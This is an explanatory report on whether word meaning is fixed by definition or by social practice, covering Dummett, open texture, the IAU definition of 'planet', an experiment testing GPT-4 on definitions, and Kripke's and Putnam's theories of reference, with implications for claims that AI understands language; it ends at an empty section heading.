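# Is word meaning fixed by definition or by social practice, and what follows for claims that AI understands?

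## What is the dispute about?

Philosophers of language disagree about what gives a word its meaning. One view is that a word like "water" has a definition, a set of conditions that anything must meet to count as water. Another is that speakers at some point attached the word to a particular substance, and the nature of that substance determines what the word applies to. A third is that "water" means what it does because English speakers use it in a certain way, correct each other's mistakes, and teach the usage to their children. These views can be combined, and a philosopher can hold different views about different words.

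The dispute matters for AI because people who say that a chatbot understands its words, or merely shuffles them, usually rely on a view of what meaning is, often without stating it.

### Which meaning a word has, and what gives it that meaning

A semantic theory specifies which meaning a word has, while metasemantics studies what makes the word have that meaning. The two questions are easy to conflate, and the philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares them to two tasks for an anthropologist studying table manners abroad. She can describe which acts at table are rude and which are polite, or she can ask what about these people makes this etiquette, rather than another, apply to them.

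David Kaplan, who named metasemantics, illustrated it with Pig Latin, the children's game of moving the start of a word to its end and adding "ay". It is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin, but why it does is a historical or sociological fact about the people who play the game.

García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, illustrates the gap with another of Lewis's ideas, that a language is an abstract object, a function that pairs strings of sounds or marks with meanings. One such function pairs "water" with water, and another is identical except that it pairs "water" with gin. Both exist in the way mathematical objects do, and neither specifies who speaks it. English speakers use the first, and the question in metasemantics is what about them makes this so. Philosophers have pointed to speakers' intentions, their conventions, the causal history of their words, structures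 deep in their psychology and the norms they enforce on one another. A few think that no informative answer exists.

Definition and social practice are rival explanations only when someone claims that a definition fixes a word's meaning independently of anything the community does. Suppose someone proposes that "water" means "clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and rivers". That is a semantic claim, a claim about what the word means. The person making it still has to explain why the English word has that definition, and the explanation could be that English speakers use it that way.

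### Extension, reference and concept

The extension of "water" is the set of things the word is true of, such as puddles, glassfuls and the contents of Lake Geneva. Reference is the relation between the word and the stuff it stands for, though many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Calling the extension a set is somewhat idealised, because a set has definite members and there is no agreed limit on how much mud a bucket of water can hold before its contents stop being water.

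Meaning must involve more than extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from W. V. Quine, in which a "cordate" is an animal with a heart and a "renate" is an animal with kidneys. Assuming that exactly the same animals have hearts and kidneys, the two words have the same extension. But "all cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "all cordates are renates" is a biological fact that someone might have to learn. Reports of belief strengthen the argument. John may believe that all cordates are cordates and have no opinion about their kidneys, so swapping one word for another with the same extension can make a true report of his belief false. Similarly, a child who believes that there is water in her glass may have no beliefs about H2O.

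The child does have a concept of water, meaning whatever it takes to think about water as water. That plausibly includes some ability to recognise it, expectations about it (it is wet, it freezes) and a readiness to draw inferences, such as that it will put out a small fire. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are and about whether a person's concept is enough to settle the extension of her word. Much of the dispute over definitions depends on the second question.

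### Realism does not need definitions

The definitional view holds that a word's meaning is a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for applying the word. Semantic realism, as the term is used here, holds that there are facts about what a word means or refers to that do not consist in what speakers accept as correct. A person can accept either view without the other. Semantic realism does not require a word to have a correct definition, even one that no dictionary has found yet.

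Many realists reject definitions. One realist approach grew out of Saul Kripke's work on names. Somebody introduces a word for a thing, in a sort of baptism, and later speakers pick the word up and intend to use it as their teachers did. None of them has to know necessary and sufficient conditions for the word to apply. Another approach, from Lewis, holds that the right interpretation of a language is the one that best combines making what its speakers say true with assigning their words to real divisions in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this second approach has some claim to be the most widely held today. It gives a large role to how speakers use a word and some role to nature, but doesn't require a definition.

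Both approaches are forms of semantic externalism, the view that what a speaker's word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), which traces the shift to Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where a different liquid is called "water". The magazine adds that someone can use "water" competently without knowing that the liquid is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Sawyer overstates slightly, since some theorists hold the internalist view that a word's meaning is an instruction for building or retrieving a mental representation. Still, the remark reflects how common it has become to believe in facts about reference without believing in definitions.

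The opposite combination is also possible. If every word in a language had an agreed definition, but a thing met that definition if and only if the community agreed that it did, the definitional view would be true of that language and semantic realism would be false.

### Michael Dummett's "semantic realism"

The British philosopher Michael Dummett used the same phrase differently, for a thesis about truth. A semantic realist in his sense believes that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true, and that a sentence can be true or false even if nobody could ever find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Challenges to Realism* gives the example "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock". No evidence survives either way, but the realist says the sentence is true if he sneezed and false if he did not. The encyclopedia's entry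 on realism uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to prove or disprove it.

Dummett's main argument against this kind of realism starts from the idea that understanding is a practical ability. Somebody who understands "this is bitter" can taste the food and tell whether the sentence is true. If she understands Goldbach's conjecture, she can weigh evidence, draw consequences, and recognise that nothing she knows settles it. But Dummett argues that none of these abilities shows that she grasps a truth-condition that might hold even if nobody could detect it. He concludes that we have no good reason to credit speakers with such a grasp, and that we should look for meaning in the publicly available conditions that justify asserting a sentence. Realists dispute this argument, but what follows does not depend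 on whether it is sound.

Dummett's thesis is independent of the claim about word meaning. Someone could hold that only communal habit makes "sneeze" mean what it does, and also that, given this meaning, Socrates either sneezed that night or did not. Realism about objects is a further claim, that rocks and seas exist whatever anyone thinks or says. Dummett suggested that the real content of that claim lay in his thesis about truth, but few philosophers have followed him. Michael Devitt objected that an idealist, who thinks that the physical world is made up of sensations, could consistently accept Dummett's thesis. From here on, this report uses "semantic realism" only in its earlier sense, which concerns what words mean and refer to.

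### How social is meaning?

The claim that meaning is social can be a platitude or a radical doctrine. In its weakest form, which everyone accepts, it means only that the sounds of words are arbitrary. Nothing about the sound of "water" suits it to water. French speakers use "eau", and either community could have settled on a different sound.

A more substantial claim is that a community's practice determines what a word refers to. English speakers use "water" around lakes, taps and rain, and they intend to keep using it as others do. These facts tie the word to one particular substance. But their practice doesn't determine the nature of that substance, and they may hold false beliefs about it for centuries.

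Social constructivism about meaning is the view that a community's practice, including its habits of agreement and correction, constitutes what a word means. In its strongest form, it holds that communal agreement constitutes correct use. A single speaker can still be wrong, because the others will not accept her use, but there is no standard beyond their agreement by which everyone could be wrong together.

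A made-up case shows the disagreement. The people of a valley call the liquid in their lakes and streams "water". They also use the word for the clear liquid from one particular spring, which is a different chemical, though none of them can tell. On one view, their practice selects what the word refers to. If it selected the stuff in the lakes, everyone in the valley is mistaken about the spring. If it selected clear liquids in general, nobody is mistaken, and determining which it selected is a hard problem for this kind of view. On the other view, their agreement constitutes correct use. Since they all agree about the spring, its liquid is water in their language, and a visiting chemist who says otherwise is proposing a new use for the word.

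Semantic realists can accept that the sounds of words are arbitrary and that social practice selects what a word refers to. They reject only the claim that agreement among speakers is what makes a use of a word correct. Evidence that words are conventional, that their uses vary between communities, or that people learn them from one another therefore does little to settle the dispute, because realists expect all of it.

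A theory can explain meaning by rules of use without accepting the strongest social claim, that being correct is nothing more than being what a community's members agree to treat as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Paul Horwich, whose rules describe regularities in an individual's use, with Robert Brandom, who starts from what a given society counts as a correct or appropriate use of a sentence. Even a theory that starts from the community needs an extra step to reach the strongest claim.

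### Why mathematics is the usual contrast

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. Mathematicians stipulate this definition, and it settles every case, including numbers too large for anyone to have written down. 91 looks prime to many people, but it is 7 times 13, so it would not be prime even if everyone believed it was. For "prime number", the definitional view and realism do go together, which may be one reason people expect them to go together for "water" and "chair".

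Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for words whose established use leaves some possible cases undecided. He thought mathematical terms were "closed", meaning that they had no open texture. A triangle, for example, is completely described by its three sides. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, thinks this is not quite right, and the history of "polyhedron" supports him. Since antiquity, mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra, solids with flat faces, without a definition that settled every case. Euler then claimed that the number of vertices, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

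According to Shapiro, nothing mathematicians had said or done before the question arose determined whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. Some wanted to exclude such "monsters", others took them to refute Euler's formula, and rigorous definitions eventually sharpened the notion. Shapiro says that such open texture has historically been more the rule than the exception in mathematics.

The contrast with ordinary words still holds, but only for mathematical terms, such as "prime number", once someone has stipulated a definition. It also depends on the assumption that words such as "divides" already have a determinate meaning. Kripke questioned that assumption by asking what makes "plus" mean addition rather than some other function that has given the same answers so far.

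### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable numerical settings. Developers show it a huge body of writing and adjust the settings until it is good at predicting what comes next. They usually then train it further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks where software can check success. The name now covers more than text models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" broadly for large models that process language, computer code, images or commands to tools. Many current systems also put the model inside a harness, ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The harness may also use feedback on the system's actions to adapt its behaviour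 through reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An argument about a program that has only ever received and produced text may therefore not apply to the systems people now use.

### Two questions about AI

Suppose an AI system prints the sentence "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain". Do the system's own words and concepts have meaning? For example, does "water" in that sentence refer to water, and does the system have a concept of water? The answers depend on what it takes for any word or concept to have a meaning, and on what the system is like.

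Whether the system understands what it printed is a separate question. "Understand" is itself a word, so the dispute about "water" applies to it too. If a definition fixes its meaning, we should find the conditions and check whether the machine meets them. If it refers to a state whose nature we have yet to discover, everyone could be wrong about which machines are in that state. And if communal agreement is what makes a use correct, a community that came to apply the word to machines as a matter of course would be applying it correctly.

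Answering whether an AI system's words refer to anything does not automatically answer whether the system understands, or vice versa. The word "water" in its output might refer to water because the system took the word over from people who use it that way, even if the system lacks something that "understand" requires. Or English speakers might correctly apply "understand" to anything that answers well enough, even though philosophers have not settled whether the machine's words refer to anything.

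## Can a definition fix what an ordinary word means?

On the definitional view, also called the classical theory, the list of conditions for "bachelor" might be *is a man* and *is unmarried*. Part of the view's appeal is that a single list would determine what the word is true of and explain both how people classify things (they check the conditions) and how they acquire new concepts (they assemble them from concepts they already have). It would also explain why people can know that bachelors are unmarried without conducting a survey.

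People use the word "definition" for several things. A stipulative definition gives a word its meaning by decision, as when a contract specifies whom "the Tenant" will refer to. A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, described the lexicographer as an empirical scientist. She writes "unmarried man" next to "bachelor" because she believes speakers already treat the two as equivalent, so her entry can't be what makes them equivalent. A real definition states the nature of a thing, as in "Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons." People talked about gold for thousands of years before they knew this.

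Of these, only stipulation creates a meaning, and nobody stipulated a meaning for "chair" or "water". A defender of the definitional view therefore has to claim that competent speakers follow a definition nobody stipulated, and that a careful enough person could write it out.

### Definitions are made of words

Suppose "bachelor" means "unmarried man". This helps only someone who knows what "unmarried" and "man" mean. If those words also get their meanings from definitions, we need the meanings of the words in those definitions, and so on. Either the chain never ends, or it loops back on itself, or it stops at words that get their meaning in some other way. (The symbol grounding problem, about whether an AI system's words refer to anything, starts from the same regress.)

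Teaching words for simple experiences by pointing doesn't by itself end the chain of definitions. If someone points at a brown patch and says "sepia", the word could name the colour, the shape or the paper. *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back* quotes Wittgenstein's remark on this case that pointing explains the word once the learner knows that it is a colour word, so she already needs some grasp of what colour words are for.

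Rudolf Carnap tried to carry out the rest of the programme by building statements about physical objects from logic and a vocabulary of immediate experience. Quine identified where this failed. Carnap gave rules for deciding when to accept a statement of the form "quality q is at place x, y, z at time t", but he never translated "is at" into the language of experience, so it remained an extra, undefined term.

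The regress shows only that definitions can't give every word its meaning. Thousands of words could still have good definitions, but even someone who thinks a definition fixes the meaning of "bachelor" needs another account of how some other words get theirs.

### Words that resist definition

Wittgenstein asked his readers to look at the things we call games and see whether they all have anything in common. Chess has winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Patience has only one player. Ring-a-ring-a-roses involves little skill. He found overlapping similarities rather than one shared feature, as in a family where some members share a nose and others a way of walking. A word with such a "family resemblance" among its instances can be usable even if they don't all meet any one condition.

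One example can't show that no definition exists, only that nobody has found one. Bernard Suits later proposed that to play a game is to try voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which fits golf well but ring-a-ring-a-roses less well. But if every competent speaker were following a definition, it would be odd that finding even a candidate takes a philosopher's ingenuity, and odder that the same is true for "knowledge", "cause" and "chair". After more than two thousand years of trying, philosophers agree on very few definitions of ordinary words.

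In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) challenged the reasons for expecting words to have definitions. They reviewed the arguments from reference, inference, sentence comprehension and concept learning, and argued that an account without definitions does better in each area. For example, linguists have often analysed "kill" as "cause to die". If people understood the word by breaking it down into that definition, one might expect the hidden structure to affect how they process sentences. The paper reports comprehension experiments that Fodor and his co-authors took as evidence against definitions for one class of supposedly definable words.

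According to Pitt (1999), who was himself defending definitions, cognitive scientists came to treat this paper as the definitive refutation of the idea that word meanings break down into parts. The experimental evidence seems too weak to support that conclusion. The experiments concern what happens in a listener's mind, and a word could have a correct definition even if listeners never break its meaning down into parts. The experiments do challenge the view that definitions explain understanding as well as extension.

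### Can we give up a definition?

If "unmarried man" is the meaning of "bachelor", then "no bachelor is married" is analytic, meaning it is true because of what its words mean, regardless of how the world is. Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym gives "no unmarried man is married", a truth of logic, so no observation should be able to make us abandon the original sentence.

Quine doubted that any sentences are special in this way. Every explanation of "analytic" that he examined relied on a related notion, such as synonymy or self-contradiction, that he found just as unclear. He proposed instead that we test our beliefs against experience together rather than one at a time. When an observation conflicts with them, we can choose which to give up. We can keep any sentence if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and no sentence is immune to revision. Some people had even proposed dropping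 the logical law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.

"Atoms are indivisible" is a more familiar example. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and indivisibility would once have been a natural part of its definition. Physicists then split atoms, kept the word and stopped treating indivisibility as a requirement. A defender of definitions will say that the meaning of "atom" changed, but on Quine's view there is no principled line between changing the word's meaning and changing our beliefs about atoms.

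Grice and Strawson (*In Defense of a Dogma*, 1956) accepted that we could give up any sentence we now hold true, but distinguished between admitting that what we said was false and starting to use the words in a different sense. Their example is someone who claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We won't believe him, but if the child explains the theory and answers questions about it, we will have to admit that he was right. If he claims instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is no freak, we eventually stop understanding him, and no child he could produce would show that his claim was literally true.

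Grice and Strawson also thought Quine's standard was unreasonable. He seemed to want a fairly strict definition of "analytic" that used no closely related terms, and "true" or "morally wrong" would fail the same test. Philosophers agree fairly well about which sentences to call analytic, including new ones that nobody taught them to classify, and Grice and Strawson took this as evidence that the word marks a real distinction. Pigden replies in *Two Dogmatists* that people would agree just as well if "analytic" covered a list of subcategories with no single real difference separating them from other sentences. This seems right about the argument from agreement, but it is a weaker objection to the example of the child, which depends on what evidence could convince us.

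I think the defence succeeds for "adult" and "bachelor", but it gives little support to the view that definitions are the source of meaning. Quine had allowed that definition clearly creates synonymy in one case, when it explicitly introduces a new abbreviation. Grice and Strawson answered that we couldn't understand synonymy by convention unless we already understood synonymy by usage, and that there cannot be rules without practices.

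Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, tried to answer Quine with a procedure. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a German speaker called Karl uses "Pferd" to mean "horse" or "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the word's extension is the same either way, and pointing at animals cannot settle the question. But the linguist can describe a horse with a single horn on its forehead and ask whether Karl would call it a "Pferd". His answer is evidence about the word's intension, Carnap's term for the general condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word. A dictionary can therefore be right or wrong about a word's intension as well as its extension, and the evidence for the intension is how a speaker is disposed to use the word.

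### Cases nobody foresaw

Carnap's procedure also revealed a problem for definitions. Karl has almost no trouble deciding which living animals are a "Mensch", a human being. But he would have nothing to say about many imaginary creatures halfway between man and dog, or man and hawk, because he has never had a reason to decide whether the word applies to them. Carnap concluded that Karl "does not completely understand his own word", though it is just as natural to say that he understands all there is to understand about it.

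Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture, discussed earlier in connection with polyhedra, was originally about words like these. His German term for it means "the porosity of concepts", and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces the idea to a dispute over whether statements about material objects can be reduced to statements about sense experience. Waismann thought they could not, because "we cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which we will use a word (quoted in Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*). His examples include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears, and radioactive gold.

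Open texture differs from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people's use of them fluctuates, and a more precise rule would help. "Gold" may cause no difficulty today but still leave some possible cases undecided, and a new rule to settle those would leave others undecided. "Mother" is a less fanciful example. For most of history, the woman who provided the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Reproductive technology made it possible for three different women to fill these roles, and nothing in the earlier use of the word determines which of them is the real mother.

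*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann confused what a word's meaning leaves open with what speakers cannot know, and that he seems to assume only definitions can draw boundaries. If the nature of gold sets the boundary for "gold", there might be a right answer about the strange metal even though no speaker's rule supplies it. But it is much harder to see what hidden nature would settle the case of "mother".

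### Replacing a word's meaning on purpose

One response is to give a word a more exact definition for some purpose, rather than search for the one it already has. Carnap called this "explication". According to Quine, a word worth explicating has some uses that are already clear. The new definition has to preserve those, but it may make the others more exact in whatever way its author chooses. Two explications can therefore serve equally well and still differ on the unclear cases.

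Lawmakers often fix the meaning of ordinary words by definition. In 1990, the British Parliament enacted that the woman who carries a child after fertility treatment, and no other woman, would be legally treated as its mother. This settled whom to put on the birth certificate, but a different legislature could have chosen the genetic parent.

Scientists define ordinary words more gradually. According to Carnap, the oldest chemistry books list many properties of water without indicating which ones a substance must have to count as water. Chemists later came to define water by its formula, H2O, and then by the structure of its molecule. They defined the elements first by atomic weight, then by position in the periodic table, and then by the composition of the nucleus. Carnap thought this made communication clearer, and it did. These successes are evidence that definitions are useful, but they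 don't show that "water" had a definition before chemists gave it one.

### The vote on "planet"

In August 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" by a show of hands. The word had originally applied to wandering lights in the sky. By the 2000s observers had found many objects beyond Neptune, and in 2003 they found one, 2003 UB313, that was larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, the new object seemed to be one too. A committee of 19 had tried to agree on a definition in 2005 and failed, according to the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), an organization of American planetary scientists.

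A second committee proposed that a planet is a body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a satellite, and has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape. Under that definition, the solar system would have had twelve planets. Eight days after that draft, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) announced a different definition in its press release of 24 August 2006. A planet in the solar system must (a) orbit the Sun, (b) be massive enough to be nearly round, and (c) have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails (c) and became a "dwarf planet", which under the resolution is not a kind of planet. A footnote lists the eight remaining planets.

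The resolution left several questions open. It covers only our solar system, so it does not define planets of other stars. It gives no figure for how round a body must be, and the IAU left borderline cases between dwarf planets and smaller bodies to a later process. It also gives no measure of how clear a planet's neighbourhood must be. The IAU's *Draft Resolution 5 for GA-XXVI* (2006) had explicitly set aside the boundary between planets and stars.

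The astronomers made discoveries about celestial bodies, but those discoveries did not show whether their definition captured what "planet" had meant all along or changed its meaning. *Planet*, an encyclopedia entry from the French institute IMCCE, describes the debate as one between a physical definition, based on roundness, and a dynamical one, based on gravitational dominance. Each picks out a real difference between bodies, and an astronomer could know everything about Pluto's shape and orbit without knowing which definition to use.

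The IAU's definition of "planet" looks like explication, so people who called Pluto a planet in 1990 were probably not making a mistake. Everyone would have been wrong about Pluto since 1930 if the word had always referred to the gravitationally dominant bodies, but I don't find that plausible, because nothing in its earlier use seems to favour dominance over roundness. The IAU's wording also suggests a change, since it called its resolution a "new definition" and its press release described the definition as the one for IAU usage.

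The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" was also a social act. Members rejected a rival resolution about "classical planets" and passed the one naming Pluto a dwarf planet by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. Ekers (2006), then the union's president, noted in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no law could enforce such decisions. The new definition governs a person's use of "planet" only if she goes along with it, and the same would be true of a proposal to redefine "understand" to include or exclude machines.

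### Carnap's robot and a language model

Carnap ended his 1955 paper by describing a robot, to show that the notion of intension involves nothing mysteriously mental. The robot can look at an object, and it has separate inputs for a description and for a word from its own language. It then affirms or denies that the word applies to the object or to anything fitting the description, or it abstains. An investigator can work out the intension of the robot's words by trying them on many cases, as with Karl. If she has the blueprint, she can calculate how the robot would answer.

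In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) built something similar with the LLM GPT-4. He supplied a definition and checked how the model applied it. Carnap's investigator instead starts from the robot's answers, or its blueprint, and infers what its words mean. Allen describes Carnap's robot as receiving a definition, both in this paper and in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, but in Carnap's version nobody gives it one.

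Allen took 50 things that Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, classes as planets, and 50 other objects less massive than stars that it does not class as planets. For each one, he gave GPT-4 a definition and a summary from Wikipedia, and asked it first to argue using only the definition and then to answer "positive" or "negative". He did this with three definitions and compared the answers with Wikidata. The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

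| Definition given to GPT-4 | Wikidata planets rejected | Other objects accepted | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford English Dictionary | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| IAU draft, 16 August 2006 | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| IAU definition, 24 August 2006 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

The model rejected one planet each time, always the same object, which its Wikipedia summary calls a brown dwarf. Allen thought the model was right and Wikidata was wrong. The objects the model wrongly accepted were all bodies beyond Neptune, the sort that had started the dispute in 2006.

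These scores do not show that GPT-4 followed the IAU's definition of "planet". The definition is true of exactly eight things, but GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 Wikidata planets, so at least 41 of those answers were wrong by that definition. When it rejected the brown dwarf, one reason it gave was that nothing showed the object orbited the Sun, so it evidently applied that requirement inconsistently. It may have relied on the ordinary use of "planet" in its training text, or on the summaries, since a Wikipedia article on a planet usually begins by stating that it is one. Allen did not test how much the instruction to use only the definition affected the answers.

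The experiment couldn't have detected open texture either, because Allen told GPT-4 to answer "negative" when it lacked the information to be sure, whereas Carnap's robot could abstain. He suggests allowing a third answer in future work. The experiment used one model in October 2023, and newer systems might follow a definition's wording more strictly. A system that did would reject nearly every planet in the sample and score close to chance. The experiment measures agreement with a community of editors' classifications, and the best-scoring definition did well partly because the model departed from it.

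### Where definitions work, and what they cost elsewhere

The claim that "water" has always had a definition faces a problem whichever definition we choose. If it was "clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and rivers", then chemists changed the word's meaning when they adopted H2O. An eighteenth-century chemist who called water an element and a later one who called it a compound would then have meant different things by "water" and so would not have been disagreeing, which is hard to believe. If the definition was H2O all along, then for most of history no speaker knew it, so it can't explain how they learned the word or decided what to apply it to, and the view was attractive because it seemed to explain those things.

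The view that definitions fix meaning works much better for terms that someone had the authority to define and other people accepted, such as "prime number" or the legal sense of "mother". It also works fairly well for a few ordinary words that depend on an institution with its own rules, such as "bachelor", though even then people hesitate over whether the Pope is a bachelor.

Units of measurement may be the best case, outside mathematics, of a definition fixing what an ordinary word means. Until 2019 a kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. In November 2018 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body responsible for such units, voted to define it instead by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics. A grocer who has heard of neither the cylinder nor the constant can still sell a kilogram of flour, because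 she got the word and her scales from other people.

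## Can the world fix a meaning that speakers do not know?

At least some people know what fixes the grocer's kilogram, but semantic externalists think a word can refer to a particular person or substance even if everything its speakers would say to describe that thing is false or equally true of something else. Kripke argued for this in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of his January 1970 Princeton lectures, first about names and then about words such as "gold" and "tiger". Putnam (1975) independently reached similar conclusions about "water" in *The meaning of 'meaning'*.

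### Names and chains of use

Kripke attacked the view that a speaker associates each name with a description, or a cluster of them, and that the name refers to whoever fits best. On this view, if someone believes that Cicero is the man who denounced Catiline, she uses "Cicero" to mean whoever denounced Catiline.

Many people know too little about the person they name to pick him out by description. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something like that, which is true of thousands of people, but he can still use the name to talk about Feynman. Others have a description that fits one person but is circular. They say that Einstein discovered relativity, and when asked what relativity is, they say it is Einstein's theory.

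False beliefs are a bigger problem. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous theorem in logic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved it, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, everyone who says "Gödel" has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they had obviously been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

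Giuseppe Peano is a real example. Many people know him only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for arithmetic. According to Kripke, Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. People who repeat the mistake have a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Dedekind. Changing the description to "the man people credit with the axioms" doesn't help, because people must already be referring to someone before they can credit him with anything.

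Kripke proposed instead that a chain of use connects a name to its bearer, starting with a sort of baptism. A later speaker in the chain refers to the person baptised, even if she has forgotten who taught her the name or is wrong about where she got it. If she learned "Cicero" from people discussing the orator, but thinks she learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, she still refers to the orator.

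A description can start a chain. The astronomer Leverrier may have introduced "Neptune" for an unseen planet that was disturbing the orbits of other planets. But the name doesn't mean "the planet that disturbs those orbits", since Neptune could have been knocked off course a million years earlier and disturbed nothing.

Not every causal chain preserves a name's reference. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, so Kripke required learners to intend to keep the name's reference. He acknowledged that this requirement takes the notion of reference for granted, and said he was offering a better picture of reference, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

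Even the right intentions may not be enough. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo misunderstood it as the name of the island. He meant to follow local usage, and later speakers meant to follow him, but the name now refers to the island. A defender of causal chains can say that repeated use for the island amounted to a new naming. That seems right, but it means that what speakers go on to do with a name can outweigh how it began. (Whether a chain can run through the text that an LLM learns from is a question for later.)

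### From names to kinds

In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that words for natural kinds, classes of things that share an underlying nature, behave like names. Kant had written that we can know gold is a yellow metal just by analysing our concept of gold. Kripke imagined that the metal was really blue and looked yellow only because of an optical illusion caused by the atmosphere around gold mines. If people discovered this, newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Iron pyrites, by contrast, looks like gold to the untrained eye but isn't gold.

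He suggested thinking of "gold" as introduced by a sample: gold is the substance that all, or almost all, of those items over there are made of. "Almost all" allows for a few lumps of pyrites in the pile. Nobody doing the naming has to know what the substance is.

If the substance people call gold turns out to be the element with atomic number 79, then nothing without that atomic number could be gold, however yellow and heavy. On this view, "gold has atomic number 79" is a necessary truth that people discovered by experiment. Philosophers had generally assumed that necessary truths could be known without experiments, and that definitions explained how.

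### The Twin Earth argument

Putnam's Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his counterpart lives on Twin Earth.

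Putnam wanted to show that two common assumptions can't both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension. By "psychological state" he meant one that doesn't require anything besides the person to exist. Being jealous of a neighbour doesn't qualify, because it requires a neighbour. The argument has three premises:

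1. Oscar and his counterpart could be in exactly the same psychological state.
2. In 1750, Oscar's word "water" was true of H2O and not of XYZ, and his counterpart's was true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. Words that differ in extension differ in meaning.

The first two premises imply that a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his word is true of. All three together imply that it doesn't determine what the word means either, or as Putnam put it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

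Putnam's argument needs Oscar and his Twin Earth counterpart to have the same psychological states. They don't have to be physical duplicates, and can't be, since more than half of a human body is water. Putnam also had examples that don't involve the liquid in anyone's body. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only metallurgists can tell the two metals apart. In another, he admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, though his word "elm" was true only of elms. These examples depend on there being experts in the community, as does Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. They are therefore better evidence that meaning depends on other speakers than that it depends on hidden chemistry.

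Putnam argued that when a speaker points at a glass and says "this is water", she means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this, and finding out what is the same liquid can take a lot of investigation. So an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken about whether it was the same liquid as the one in Lake Michigan. This was Putnam's answer to an objection someone could raise, that "water" in 1750 was true of any clear, drinkable liquid, including XYZ.

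Putnam made a similar argument about Archimedes. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold available to the ancient Greeks but fails modern ones. He says Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. If "gold" meant whatever passed the current tests, Archimedes would have been right, and the word would have changed its meaning every time the tests improved. Putnam thought this would make it a miracle that scientists can communicate their results.

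This is a good argument against identifying the meaning of "gold" with a set of tests. It is weaker against the suggestion that nothing people had said or intended by 1750 determined whether "same liquid" required the same composition or just the same behaviour, and that chemists settled the question later. People had always worried about counterfeit gold, so they plausibly meant the word "gold" to depend on the metal's underlying nature. It is less clear that they intended anything similar for "water".

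**Does a different extension mean a different meaning?** The word "I" refers to a different person when a different person says it, but its meaning stays the same. Putnam thought "water" is a little like this, since it applies to whatever is the same liquid as the water around the speaker. He conceded that one could therefore say "water" has the same meaning on both planets, but he chose not to. He later wrote in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that a translator might treat the Twin Earth word as the same word or as one with a different meaning, depending on the purpose of the translation, though a lexicographer should count it as different in meaning. The third premise looks partly like a decision about how to use "meaning", and the conclusion about extension doesn't depend on it.

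### Which of a sample's kinds gets the name?

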